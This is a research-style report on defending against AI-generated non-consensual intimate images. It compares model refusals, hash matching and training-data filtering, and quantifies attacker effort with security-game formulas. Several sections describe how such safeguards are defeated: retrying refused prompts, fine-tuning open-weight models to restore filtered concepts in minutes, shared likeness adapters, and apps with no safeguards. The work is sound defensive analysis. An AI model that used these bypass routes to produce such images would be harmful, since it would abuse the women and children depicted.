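# Model Refusals and Hash Matching as Defences Against Synthetic Intimate Images

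## Synthetic intimate images and the points at which they can be stopped

A synthetic intimate image is a nude or sexual image or video of a real person that was made or altered with AI and created or shared without that person's consent. Most of the people depicted are women and girls. The definition excludes sexual pictures of invented characters and authentic private photographs leaked by a former partner, although victims of leaks use the same reporting forms. Researchers use several abbreviations for these images, including SNCII, SNEACI and AIG-NCII. Newspapers tend to write "deepfake pornography". *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that activists reject this phrase because "pornography" implies consent. If the person depicted is a child, the image is also child sexual abuse material, and older and stricter laws apply.

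There is less agreement on how much skin makes an image intimate. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counts semi-nude depictions as intimate, and many of the requests in the best-known recent case were for bikini images. A detector that looks for exposed nudity will miss some of these images.

Ding and colleagues distinguish between creating an image, distributing it, and threatening to do either, which they link to financial extortion. These acts do not always occur together. A pupil can make an image of a classmate and keep it on a phone, and a blackmailer can get money without publishing anything. ISD read requests for such images and found that the motives included control and public humiliation as well as sexual gratification. For someone who wants to humiliate the victim, the point of making an image is to post it. A defence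 that acts on uploads therefore does not reduce the harm of creation, and it helps against threats only by weakening the threat to publish.

In December 2017 journalists found Reddit users putting the faces of famous women onto the bodies of pornographic performers with a face-swap model. Reddit banned the forum two months later, and many of its members moved to a dedicated site. An "undressing" app called DeepNude had more than 95,000 active users in 2019. The early tools mostly used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and good results took skill. Stable Diffusion, a far better image model that anyone could download, was released in 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that the analysis firm Graphika had tied the boom in undressing apps to free models like this one, and that the 34 providers it tracked drew 24 million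 visitors in September 2023 alone. By late December 2025 users of the social network X no longer needed a special app and were getting its built-in chatbot, Grok, to sexualise thousands of photographs of women and girls.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux and the video generator Wan are all diffusion models. Some chatbots use other designs, but the user still enters text or a photograph and gets a picture back.

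Training starts with a picture and its caption. Software adds varying amounts of random noise to the picture, and the network has to predict the noise. The noisy picture is x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε, where x_0 is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. The network estimates ε from the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and ε. After enough captioned pictures (the large collections hold billions), the network is very good at recovering a picture from a noisy version.

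Generation reverses this process. The program starts with pure static, has the network estimate the noise, subtracts part of it, and repeats, typically a few dozen times. The user's text steers every step. Because the static never contained a picture, the result is a new image that fits the text and resembles what the training pictures had in common. The model has no collection of photographs to cut from, so AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* is literally wrong when it describes undressing tools as "remixing existing photos of nude bodies". But the bodies the model draws derive from photographs of real people, including sex workers. The people in those photographs are a second group whom these tools exploit.

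A user who starts from a photograph can edit it or use it as a likeness for a new scene. In editing, the model fills a chosen region to match its surroundings, and the rest of the photograph stays unchanged. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) point out in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* that Adobe sells this technique in Photoshop as "generative fill". In an abusive edit, the face, pose and room are real and the body is invented. A generated scene is entirely synthetic, and the model needs a source for the person's looks. Face swapping, the oldest method, puts the target's face on somebody else's body.

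In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) sorted 24,105 synthetic intimate files from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan, which they had followed for 41 days. They counted 13,539 generated scenes, 8,203 videos and 2,363 edited photographs. The count of edited photographs is the least certain, because they had to train their own detector for these on just 206 pictures. A commercial detector of AI images tends to classify an edited photograph as real, since most of it is real.

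Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. It can add an ability or restore one that the developer removed. Retraining a whole model requires powerful hardware, so hobbyists usually make an adapter instead. This is a small add-on file, often called a LoRA (for low-rank adaptation), that changes what the base model draws without altering the base model itself. Where the base model has a table of numbers W, the adapter supplies two thin tables, B and A, and the program computes with W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin tables have width 8, B and A together hold 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. About 20 photographs of a person are enough to train an adapter that reproduces that person's looks. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found 156 such files, targeting 141 female celebrities, in 165 days of 4chan posts.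 Private individuals used to have some protection because few pictures of them were available, but that protection has mostly gone, since many current tools need only one photograph.

### Hosted services and open-weight models

A hosted service is a generator that runs on its provider's computers. The provider has the user's prompt, any uploaded photograph, the generated image and the account details, so it can log them, refuse the request or close the account. Refusal here means any decision not to produce or return an image, whether it comes from the model or from filters around it.

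An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run privately and change. The developer cannot see how a downloaded copy is used, and the user can remove its safeguards. The policy institute IISD, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, singles out open-weight models as the ones whose misuse is harder to prevent and trace. Abusers also give up little quality by using them. An earlier update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, though that comparison covers AI models in general and is only a rough guide to image generators.

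Hosted services do not always block synthetic intimate images, though. A nudify app is a website or app sold for turning ordinary photographs into such images, and it is a hosted service when it runs on the operator's servers. The operator could see and refuse every request but does not want to, because these images are what the app sells. In March 2026 ISD counted 181 websites where a visitor could upload a picture of a real person and get a sexualised one back. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and some charged as little as a dollar per image. Of the 163 that opened from the United Kingdom, two checked the visitor's age.

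### One image, from training data to removal

Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred primary sources to map the technologies behind synthetic intimate images. They sorted eleven kinds of technology into five roles.

| Role | Kinds of technology | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative models; interfaces | LAION-5B; Stable Diffusion; nudify apps and chatbots |
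| Distribution | Distribution channels | Social networks; dedicated sites |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; advertisement platforms; app stores | Forum threads; Google; Instagram; Apple's App Store |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms; critical service providers | Hugging Face and Civitai; Cloudflare |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | Visa; PayPal; cryptocurrencies |

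The "whack-a-mole" in their title refers to displacement, in which abuse moves to another tool or site after someone closes or restricts the first. The map also includes companies that need never handle an image. A hosting firm sees a domain, and a card network sees a merchant. ISD found nudify sites whose card payments passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which can hide even the merchant from the card network.

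The first chance to stop a synthetic intimate image comes years before anyone picks a victim, when a developer collects training data. The developer has every picture at hand and can remove chosen kinds of image before training, which is called dataset filtering. Many developers did not do this thoroughly. Researchers have found pornography, non-consensual images and in some cases child abuse material in general-purpose collections such as LAION-5B. Leonie Oehmig explains in ISD's *Popular image generation models are creating deepfake nudes* (2026) that models trained on sexual pictures can produce them unless a company adds safeguards. Training data also limit what a model can produce. DeepNude, for example, could not produce nude images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

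Once the model exists, the developer can still try concept erasure, which means changing the trained model, or how it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. The developer can test outputs but cannot see what others do with downloaded copies. Developer platforms, where people publish fine-tuned models and adapters, can see file names, descriptions and sample pictures. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) gives two reasons why checking the model itself is difficult: an auditor should not generate the images to prove that a model can make them, and the wording that triggers them may be obscure.

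At the interface, someone uploads a photograph and asks for a synthetic image. This is the only point where a single company holds the victim's picture, the request and the output. The company cannot tell whether the person pictured has consented, because a filter cannot distinguish a photograph of the user from one of the user's colleague. A blunt solution is to refuse sexual edits of any realistic person, but many companies do not. Daffalla and colleagues tested 155 face-swap apps from Apple's and Google's stores, using computer-generated faces and nude bodies. None of the apps advertised itself as a nudify app. Seventy per cent had no technical safeguard (80% of those from Apple's store and 59% from Google's), and the testers did not try to bypass any safeguards.

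App stores are one step removed from the interface. They review an app when it is submitted but know much less about what it does later. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight*, reported on a network of more than 400 apps and sites that posed as harmless tools. Apple said the apps had complied at review and the developers later changed the web content they loaded, according to 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. Apple removed 19 of them. Apps removed from a store can also keep working on phones that already have them, as the Tech Transparency Project (2026) found on its test devices in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps*.

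When someone posts the image, the platform has the file and the account that posted it. Its software can estimate whether the picture is sexual, and perhaps whether it is synthetic, but neither estimate shows whether the person depicted consented. On a site that allows adult material, the picture does not stand out. If the sender uses an end-to-end encrypted messenger, the company that runs it has no readable copy to examine.

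When people copy a posted image, platforms can use fingerprints called hashes to find the copies. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image, so it can also find near copies. Each platform can check only what its own users post, so hash sharing gives the hashes of reported images to many platforms, which can then look for copies without anyone sending them the picture.

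Search engines can drop a page from their results, though the page stays online. They can also stop directing people to nudify tools. In ISD's data, 25% of visits to the ten most popular nudify sites came from unpaid search results and 52.5% were direct. Delisting these sites could therefore deter many new users but have little effect on regular ones.

Takedown, in which a platform removes an image after a report, comes last. The person depicted commonly has to learn that the image exists, find it and fill in the form. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett examined the reporting systems of seven large services and found them cumbersome and opaque. Most kept a reported image visible while deciding whether to remove it. American law now gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a report.

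Dataset filtering, concept erasure and refusal all act before an image exists, so they don't depend on a victim knowing about the image or a moderator reviewing it. Hash matching requires an image that someone has already found and fingerprinted, so it misses the first posting and any newly generated picture of the same woman. However, it works the same way whichever program made the picture, including an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company can refuse the request.

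### What runs inside a nudify app

A safeguard in a generator prevents only abuse that would have used that generator. Ding and colleagues knew of no study of which generators nudify apps use. The sites advertise generative AI but do not name the model, so outsiders cannot tell which models or training datasets the images come from.

The most common guess is that apps for making synthetic intimate images run on open models. ISD describes the tools as typically built on models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and Graphika argued in 2023 that the apps took off as free models appeared. The guess is reasonable, since an open model costs nothing to license and has no provider who might cut the operator off. But the timing is weak evidence, and an operator could also be reselling access to a company's hosted model with poor filters. The two cases call for different remedies. A hosted provider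 could close the operator's account immediately. If the operator runs an open model on its own servers, the developer could only have acted before releasing the model, so pressure now has to be put on the app itself, its web host and its payments.

Better evidence looks obtainable. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) trained a small network to identify which generator made a picture from low-level traces in patches of it. The network was right 98.9% of the time with 25 candidate generators and 95.0% with 27 on a second test set, and it could group pictures from generators that were not in its training data. An auditor could feed nudify apps photographs of invented people, much as Daffalla and colleagues did with face-swap apps, and run the outputs through such a network. The method may not work as well on edited photographs, because most of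 their patches come from a camera.

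## Theory: what a refusal and a hash match can each prevent

When a generator refuses a request, the user can try again. A safeguard inside a generator therefore adds effort more often than it rules an image out, and its value depends on how much effort it adds. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to calculate that effort. The paper examines whether dataset filtering protects children, but the calculation applies to any image that a developer does not want a model to make.

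### The security game

Creţu and colleagues use a game, of the kind cryptographers use, between an attacker and the developer of a model M. The attacker first applies an adaptation method T, which may leave the model unchanged, to get M′ = T(M). The attacker then chooses a prompt and the random noise from which generation starts, and M′ turns them into one picture. A function L labels the picture, and the attacker wins if it has the labels they wanted. For a synthetic intimate image, these would be nudity and the likeness of a particular person, and perhaps the look of a real photograph. Each extra requirement makes a win less likely. L has to reflect what an abuser would accept, so the researchers mostly used human raters to label the pictures.

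Let r be the probability that one attempt wins. All of n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − r)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. Q is the smallest n that brings this up to a chosen level α:

Q = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r), rounded up

To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs 14 attempts when r = 0.2, 299 when r = 0.01 and 2,995 when r = 0.001. For small r the number is close to 3/r, so if a safeguard makes success ten times rarer, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts.

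The total time is t1 + t2·Q, where t1 is the time to adapt the model and t2 is the time to make and check one picture. The developer picks a limit, t_max, and the defence holds against this attacker if the total time is at least t_max. Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example. If an attempt takes ten seconds, a safeguard that defeats 999 attempts in 1,000 delays the attacker by only a little over eight hours. To reach 20 years through failed attempts alone, r would have to be about one in 21 million.

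Few people who want a synthetic intimate image of a colleague will keep trying through eight hours of failures, so a much lower t_max may be enough for them. Creţu et al. considered more determined people, who already break the law, can pool the cost of computers and may not mind waiting days.

Nobody can prove that r is low for every attacker, because that would mean searching every prompt, every starting noise pattern and every method of adaptation. A test covers only the attackers its designers thought of, so the Q it measures is an upper limit on what a cleverer attacker would need.

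The formula also assumes that r stays the same and that attempts are independent, and neither is quite true. Someone who learns from a failure needs fewer attempts than the formula gives. Repeating a refused request does not help if the filter always gives the same answer to the same request.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies language models that get many tries at each problem, and shows that the formula works for any single problem but not for the average over problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose half of all abusive requests have r = 0.2 and the other half have r = 0.001. Using the average r, about 0.1, the formula gives 95% success after 29 attempts. But 29 attempts would succeed for only 51% of the requests, and reaching 95% would take 2,302. An auditor who publishes only the average therefore makes the hard requests look easier than they are, and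 the easy ones harder.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that it is reasonable to assign probabilities to deliberate attacks, because the defender is still uncertain about who will attack, when, and with what success, and probability describes that uncertainty. They add that the numbers need not be accurate to be useful, since a model can show which parameter matters most across a wide range of values. The formulas below are useful in that way.

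### Raising Q, raising t1

Users of a hosted service normally cannot change the model, so t1 is zero and the protection depends on Q. (Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives the attacker a limited choice of T.) The provider can raise Q by training the model to refuse, by filtering prompts and uploads, or by checking pictures before it returns them.

A provider can also count failures, which the game leaves out. Suppose it closes an account after five failed attempts and notices every failure. At r = 0.01, one account has a 4.9% chance of producing an image, and the 299 attempts needed for 95% success must be spread over 60 accounts. If opening an account takes ten minutes, the total time rises from fifty minutes to nearly eleven hours. At r = 0.2, three accounts are enough, so bans help most where the filter is already good. Creţu and colleagues warn that abusers can hold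 several accounts, and how much a ban helps depends on how hard it is to open another account.

With an open-weight model, there is no account to close, nobody counts the attempts, and the attacker can choose T freely. On one professional graphics card, Creţu and colleagues needed 16 minutes to fine-tune a model and 36 minutes to teach it a particular person's appearance. If the 16 minutes of fine-tuning bring r back to 0.2, 14 attempts at ten seconds each add 2 minutes 20 seconds, for a total of about 18 minutes. Even if the developer managed to halve r to 0.1, the attacker would need only another two and a half minutes. So Q hardly matters here, and an open-weight model is safe only if t1 is close to t_max. In practice, adapting the model would have to take about as much work as training one from scratch.

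Even that may be optimistic, because the game has a single attacker who spends the full t1. Medeiros and colleagues found that people share adapters on 4chan. Once one person has done the work, t1 for everyone else is the time it takes to find and download a file.

### A formula for hash matching

Hash matching acts only on images that already exist, so it prevents no creation at all, however well it works. It can only prevent views:

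share of views prevented = f × p × m × v

- f is the share of images that someone finds and fingerprints. Illustrative value: 0.4.
- p is the share of uploads that reach participating platforms. Illustrative value: 0.5.
- m is the share of copies that the software matches. Illustrative value: 0.9.
- v is the share of views that come after the fingerprint exists. Illustrative value: 0.6.

The product is 0.108, so hash matching would prevent 10.8% of views. These values are made up to show how the formula behaves, so the result is not an estimate. Strictly, each factor applies only to what remains after the previous one, so p must describe only uploads of images that someone has found, which may go to different places from uploads of other images.

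The matching software's input is already 0.9, so improving it would help least. Perfect software would raise the result only to 12%, but if victims or moderators found every image, the result would be 27%.

There is some evidence on how large v might be, though it comes from other kinds of post. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite half-lives for posts, meaning the time in which a post draws half of its direct responses: 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. They then treat harmful posts like an infection. Let n be the number of further harmful posts that one post directly sets off if it stays up, and n_Δ the number it sets off before removal at time Δ. The share of harm avoided is

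(n − n_Δ) / (1 − n_Δ)

If n is 0.75 and removal comes at the half-life, n_Δ is 0.375 and the formula gives a 60% reduction in harm. If n is 0.44, removal at the half-life gives a 28% reduction. The formula counts the first post as part of the harm, and no removal can undo that post, so removal prevents a larger share of the harm when a post spreads readily. The formula also assumes that moderators remove each later post after the same delay Δ. Hash matching can stop copies sooner, since it can block them at upload.

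Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, measured something similar on the Facebook pages of American news sources. Posts there drew 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. In a normal period, posts that disappeared did so after a median of 21 hours, which prevented only about 21% of the engagement they would have had. With v = 0.21 in place of 0.6, hash matching prevents 3.8% of views.

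Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) got a value of roughly 0.6 in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* when they simulated a network that removes illegal posts within a day on average. But from TikTok's own records they estimated an average delay of six days for non-consensual intimate images. In their exponential model, a post survives to time t with probability e^(−t/τ), so with τ = 6 days about 85% of such images are still up after one day. Most platforms report acting within a day of being notified, so much of the delay probably comes before anyone reports the post. Finding posts earlier would therefore raise both v and f, while responding faster to reports would do less.

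These results could understate v for synthetic intimate images. None of these studies measured how views of such images build up over time. A news post gets few views after two days, but people may repost an intimate image for years, so most of its views could still be to come when a victim fingerprints it in the first week.

Regulators have the most influence over p. In its *Statement* (2026), published in May, the British communications regulator Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching to certain services, and expected the measure to come into force in the autumn. A site that exists to share these images has no reason to take part voluntarily.

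### A formula for refusals

For refusals the chain is shorter:

share of images prevented = s × q × (1 − d)

Here s is the share of images that people would make on services that refuse if those services did not refuse, q is the refusal rate, and d is displacement, the share of refused users who then make the image elsewhere. With inputs that are again illustrative, s = 0.5, q = 0.9 and d = 0.4, refusals prevent 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 27% of images.

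| Input | Illustrative value | Result if the value rises by 0.1 | Result if the value is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hash matching (10.8% of views)** | | | |
| Images found and fingerprinted | 0.4 | 13.5% | 27.0% |
| Uploads reaching participating platforms | 0.5 | 13.0% | 21.6% |
| Copies matched | 0.9 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Views after the fingerprint | 0.6 | 12.6% | 18.0% |
| **Refusals (27% of images)** | | | |
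| Images made on refusing services | 0.5 | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Refusal rate | 0.9 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Refused users who do not go elsewhere | 0.6 | 31.5% | 45.0% |

When factors are multiplied, increasing the smallest one by a given amount raises the result most. For hash matching, the smallest factor is f, which represents finding the images. For refusals, it is s, which the refusing companies can do little about. A company that already refuses 90% of requests can add three percentage points to the result by refusing them all, but it could do much more good by persuading a competitor to start refusing.

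Auditors usually measure the refusal rate per request, but the formula uses the rate per person. If a service refuses 90% of requests and each user tries five times, only 0.9^5, or 59%, of users get no image. Refusals then prevent 17.7% of images, down from 27% when each user tries once. Account bans help by limiting the number of tries.

Researchers can also easily get s wrong. The natural source for s is work like that of Cui and colleagues, who traced the tools behind one 4chan board's images, but a count of existing images leaves out the ones that refusals prevented. If a service reliably refuses abusive requests, few abusive images will come from it, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the service never mattered.

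Displacement is the hardest input to estimate. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, found that activity rose on three other sites around the time a large dedicated site closed. But those are sites for sharing images, whereas d concerns people whom a generator has just refused. Some of them acted on impulse and will drop the idea, while others will open another tool within a minute.

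In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian compared systems whose safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts with systems that are only as safe as their least careful participant. The value of d matters so much because it determines which kind of system refusals form. If every refused user moves on (d = 1), a single generator that never refuses undoes the refusals of all the others. Each refusing company adds its own share of protection if nobody moves on (d = 0). In practice, d lies somewhere between. Hash matching is closer to the additive case because each platform that joins protects its own users whatever the others do, although uploaders can also move.

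On these inputs, refusals prevent 2.5 times as much as hash matching, but this ranking could change. Refusals would fall to hash matching's 10.8% if refusing services accounted for only a fifth of images, or if 76% of refused users went elsewhere, and both figures are plausible. Hash matching would reach refusals' 27% only if someone found every image.

Also, one of the two percentages is a share of images and the other is a share of views. If 70% of all harm came from views and 30% came from threats and the making of images, 10.8% of views would account for about 7.6% of the harm.

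### Using both

To combine the two results one has to put them in the same unit. Assume that the images refusals prevent would have drawn an average number of views, so that 27% of images is also 27% of views. Assume too that the defences are independent, meaning that hash matching works as well on the images that get past refusals as it would have on the rest. Then 73% of views survive refusals and 89.2% of those survive hash matching. Together the defences prevent

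1 − (1 − 0.27)(1 − 0.108) = 34.9%

or about 35%.

The assumption that the two defences fail independently is probably wrong. Littlewood and Strigini note that claims of independent failure are hard to justify and rarely correct, and that in experiments, separately written versions of a program tended to fail on the same inputs. Here, whether each defence works depends on the kind of abuser. A casual user may go to a well-known chatbot and post the result on a large social network, where both defences apply. A committed one may run an open-weight model at home and post on a forum that belongs to no hash-sharing scheme. Suppose each kind of user makes half the images, and both defences work only against the casual half. With the averages still at 27% and 10.8%, the combined result drops to 32%, because hash matching now works only on the casual users' images, more than half of which refusals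 have already prevented.

The defences could also complement each other. If hash matching worked only on images from the committed half, the two effects would not overlap and would add up to 37.8%. Littlewood and Strigini regard the real aim of layered defence as making each layer strongest against whatever is most likely to get through the others. Hash matching partly suits this aim because it works regardless of which program made the picture. But it would also have to cover the forums where such pictures circulate, and it can't while they stay outside the scheme.

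A few points either way is not much next to the uncertainty in s, f or d. Dependence matters far more when each layer is strong. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the attractive version of the arithmetic, in which ten independent protections that each fail one time in ten all fail together once in ten billion. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection systems at particle accelerators, adds a probability q_cc that a single cause defeats two barriers at once. The chance that both fail is then

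q_cc + (1 − q_cc) · q1 · q2

where q1 and q2 are their separate failure probabilities. With q1 = q2 = 0.01, the product is one in 10,000. A common cause with a probability of only one in 1,000 makes the total eleven times larger.

Refusals alone let through 73% of abuse and hash matching alone lets through 89.2%, so a shared cause of failure of this size would not be noticeable. It would start to matter if both defences improved. If a tenth of all abuse consists of images that people make on their own computers and share in encrypted chats, the two defences together cannot prevent more than 90% of abuse, however much each improves.

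## Experiments on filtering training data

Dataset filtering aims to produce a model that cannot generate the kinds of image left out of its training data. Creţu and colleagues divide the process into four decisions: which concept to remove, how to define it, how to detect it among what may be billions of image-caption pairs, and which parts of the generator to train on the remaining data. The last decision matters because the generator includes a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and developers usually reuse one that someone else trained on other data.

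Removing illegal images from the training data is not enough, because generators can combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse material. According to Fortune (2023), researchers long believed that this was the only way some generators produced such images. To prevent it, a developer has to remove one of the two concepts from the training data completely. Creţu et al. chose to remove images of children, since "sexually explicit conduct" is much harder to define.

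A synthetic intimate image of an adult combines nudity with the likeness of a particular person. The likeness usually comes from photographs the user supplies after training, so the developer cannot filter it out. The developer can instead remove nudity from the training data, or remove all people. *Who's in and who's out* (2024) discusses removing all people and points out that the software for detecting them makes errors.

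### Hash lists on training sets

Platforms compare uploads against lists of hashes to find copies of known images, and a developer can check a training set against the same lists. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to web images with their captions. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory took links that LAION's classifier had marked as unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a perceptual hashing tool. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then checked the matches, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. The search would have missed most images that the classifier had wrongly marked as safe.

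LAION, the non-profit that compiled the dataset, withdrew it and released a cleaned version eight months later. It obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (LAION, 2024). It already had hashes of its own images, computed in 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare the two lists without opening any links. Using these and further hashes from Thiel, it removed 2,236 links. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound does not account for resized copies or unknown images, because the hashes were cryptographic, which match only exact copies, and the lists contain only images that somebody has already reported.

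Amazon has since filtered training data on a far larger scale. NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, counted 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI in 2025, according to its *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of them. Stanford CIS relays Amazon's statement that none of its 380,000 reports from the first half of the year concerned AI-generated material. They were hash matches to known photographs of real victims, found in data collected for training. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon removed the pictures before training but did not tell NCMEC where they came from, and NCMEC could do nothing with the reports.

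Hash lists stop developers from training on a record of somebody's abuse, which is reason enough to use them. They barely change what a model can generate, because removing 2,236 links out of 5.8 billion leaves both ingredients in place. LAION's stricter cleaned version drops 176 million links, about 3% of the original, mostly because the classifier scored the pictures as likely to be sexual.

### How many images a filter misses

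No hash list exists for a concept like "child", so a developer has to rely on software that recognises it. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 detectors. Some estimated ages from faces, some used a model that can read images to answer a question about the picture, and some searched the captions for any of up to 556 words and phrases. They ran the tests on 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a carefully cleaned set of captioned web images, and 2,000 from LAION-Face, a less carefully cleaned set of pictures containing faces.

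The best detector combined image and caption. It found 93.9% of the images of children in the CC3M sample but wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children, so only about one in three of the images it flagged showed a child. On LAION-Face, another combination found 92.4% of them, but running it over the whole set would have cost $23,400 and taken 11,920 days, processing one image at a time. The researchers therefore used the CC3M method on both sets. On LAION-Face it caught 87.3%, which left an estimated 518,776 images of children, or about 2% of the images that remained.

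### Models trained with and without the filter

Creţu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch on each dataset, with and without the filter. They kept the starting values, the order of the data and the random noise the same, so that differences in the output could be attributed to the filter. They could not test abuse material for legal and ethical reasons, so they used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in. Glasses, like nudity, change how a person looks and can make it harder to tell that the person is a child. The researchers recruited 1,135 people online, and at least three of them judged each picture. The table lists the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

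| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Training images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of images the filter removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Child images left (estimate) | 9,800 | 518,776 |
| Attempts on the filtered model, prompts written by hand | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts on the filtered model, automated prompt search | 9 | 7 |
| Extra attempts after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |

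Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23% per attempt. At that rate, someone who gave up after five tries would still have succeeded more than 70% of the time, so this filter would hardly have stopped a casual user.

The filter did have some effect. Raters were clearly less sure that the filtered models' pictures showed a child in glasses, and the children in them looked seven or eight years older, in their mid-teens on average. Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children undid most of this. The age gap shrank to about three years, and the number of attempts returned almost exactly to the unfiltered model's level.

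The most informative test for synthetic intimate images involved specific people. The researchers taught models trained on filtered and unfiltered data the appearance of three child actors who had become famous only after the datasets were collected. Five members of the team rated the results, because it would have been wrong to show them to strangers, and found no significant difference in likeness between the two kinds of model. The test was small, with 120 pictures in all, but the result is what one would expect if the user's photographs supply whatever the filter removed.

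Creţu et al. tested the effect of a perfect filter using the Pokémon Sprigatito, which first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained, so the training data contained no images of it. No prompt they tried produced Sprigatito. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, the model produced Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name contains the Spanish word for kitten, which might have helped, but a scrambled name worked about as well, in 85 of 100 attempts. A perfect filter may well stop people who can only type prompts, but it does not stop anyone who can fine-tune the model.

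### Damage to ordinary pictures

Filtering out images of children also removes photographs of many other things, because children appear in those photographs too. A standard measure of overall image quality barely changed in most comparisons, but prompts for single concepts revealed several changes.

- The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at drawing playgrounds. Every picture in that dataset has a face in it, and on a playground the face is usually a child's. The same filter did no significant harm to playgrounds on CC3M, where more than half of the pictures contain no people.
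- Requests for "woman" still produced women, but on LAION-Face the results looked more often like paintings than photographs.
- Requests for "mother" produced women who looked about nine years older on LAION-Face and more than twelve years older on CC3M.

A filter with fewer false alarms fixed the problems with women and mothers on LAION-Face. On CC3M, however, it caused new problems, with fewer recognisable playgrounds and more mothers who looked like paintings. Some of the damage therefore comes from removing images of children at all, however accurate the filter is.

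### From child images to adult nudity

Creţu and colleagues did not test a filter for adult nudity, so it is unclear how far their results apply to one. Glasses are a small, common object, and a model may find them easier to add to a child than sexual content. If so, the experiment makes abuse look easier than it is. But the models were also small, low-resolution copies of a 2022 design, and the researchers expect a model trained on billions of pictures to need fewer attempts, since the same filter would leave more images of children in the training data.

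Nudity may also be easier or harder to detect than age. Software may recognise a naked body more easily than it can tell a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old. But someone has to decide whether swimwear, medical photographs and Renaissance paintings count as nudity, and whatever stays in the dataset teaches the model something about bodies. The experiments also covered only images generated from text, not edits of uploaded photographs.

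The fine-tuning result is the most likely to carry over, because the Sprigatito test did not depend on leftover images. If 200 pictures are enough to teach a model a new cartoon character, teaching it nudity would probably not be much harder, given how many pictures of it are available.

### A model trained without people

A developer who removes all pictures of people from the training data does not have to define nudity. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's attempt at this. OpenAI withheld its main image model and released a small one trained on filtered data. The researchers labelled several thousand pictures by hand, trained a classifier on them, and set it to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people. They found no misses in a check of 1,024 further images, but a check of this size cannot rule out a miss rate of 0.3%. In a collection of several hundred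 million images, that rate could leave hundreds of thousands with people in them.

Even so, when they tried to make the filtered model draw people, it never produced a recognisable human, although leftover pictures had been enough to defeat the child filter. One likely reason for the difference is that a model trained without images of children still has millions of images of adults to work from, and adults resemble teenagers. A model trained without images of people has nothing comparable. A nudity filter would probably be closer to the child filter in this respect, since images of clothed bodies, beachwear and statues would stay in the training data.

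The people-free model could still edit photographs, and Nichol and colleagues wrote that its potential for misuse needed more research. When they paired it with a public model trained on unfiltered data, the combination produced some recognisable facial expressions. They did not report trying to restore the filtered model's ability to draw people by fine-tuning. Its main drawback is that few customers want an image generator that cannot draw people.

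### Stable Diffusion 2

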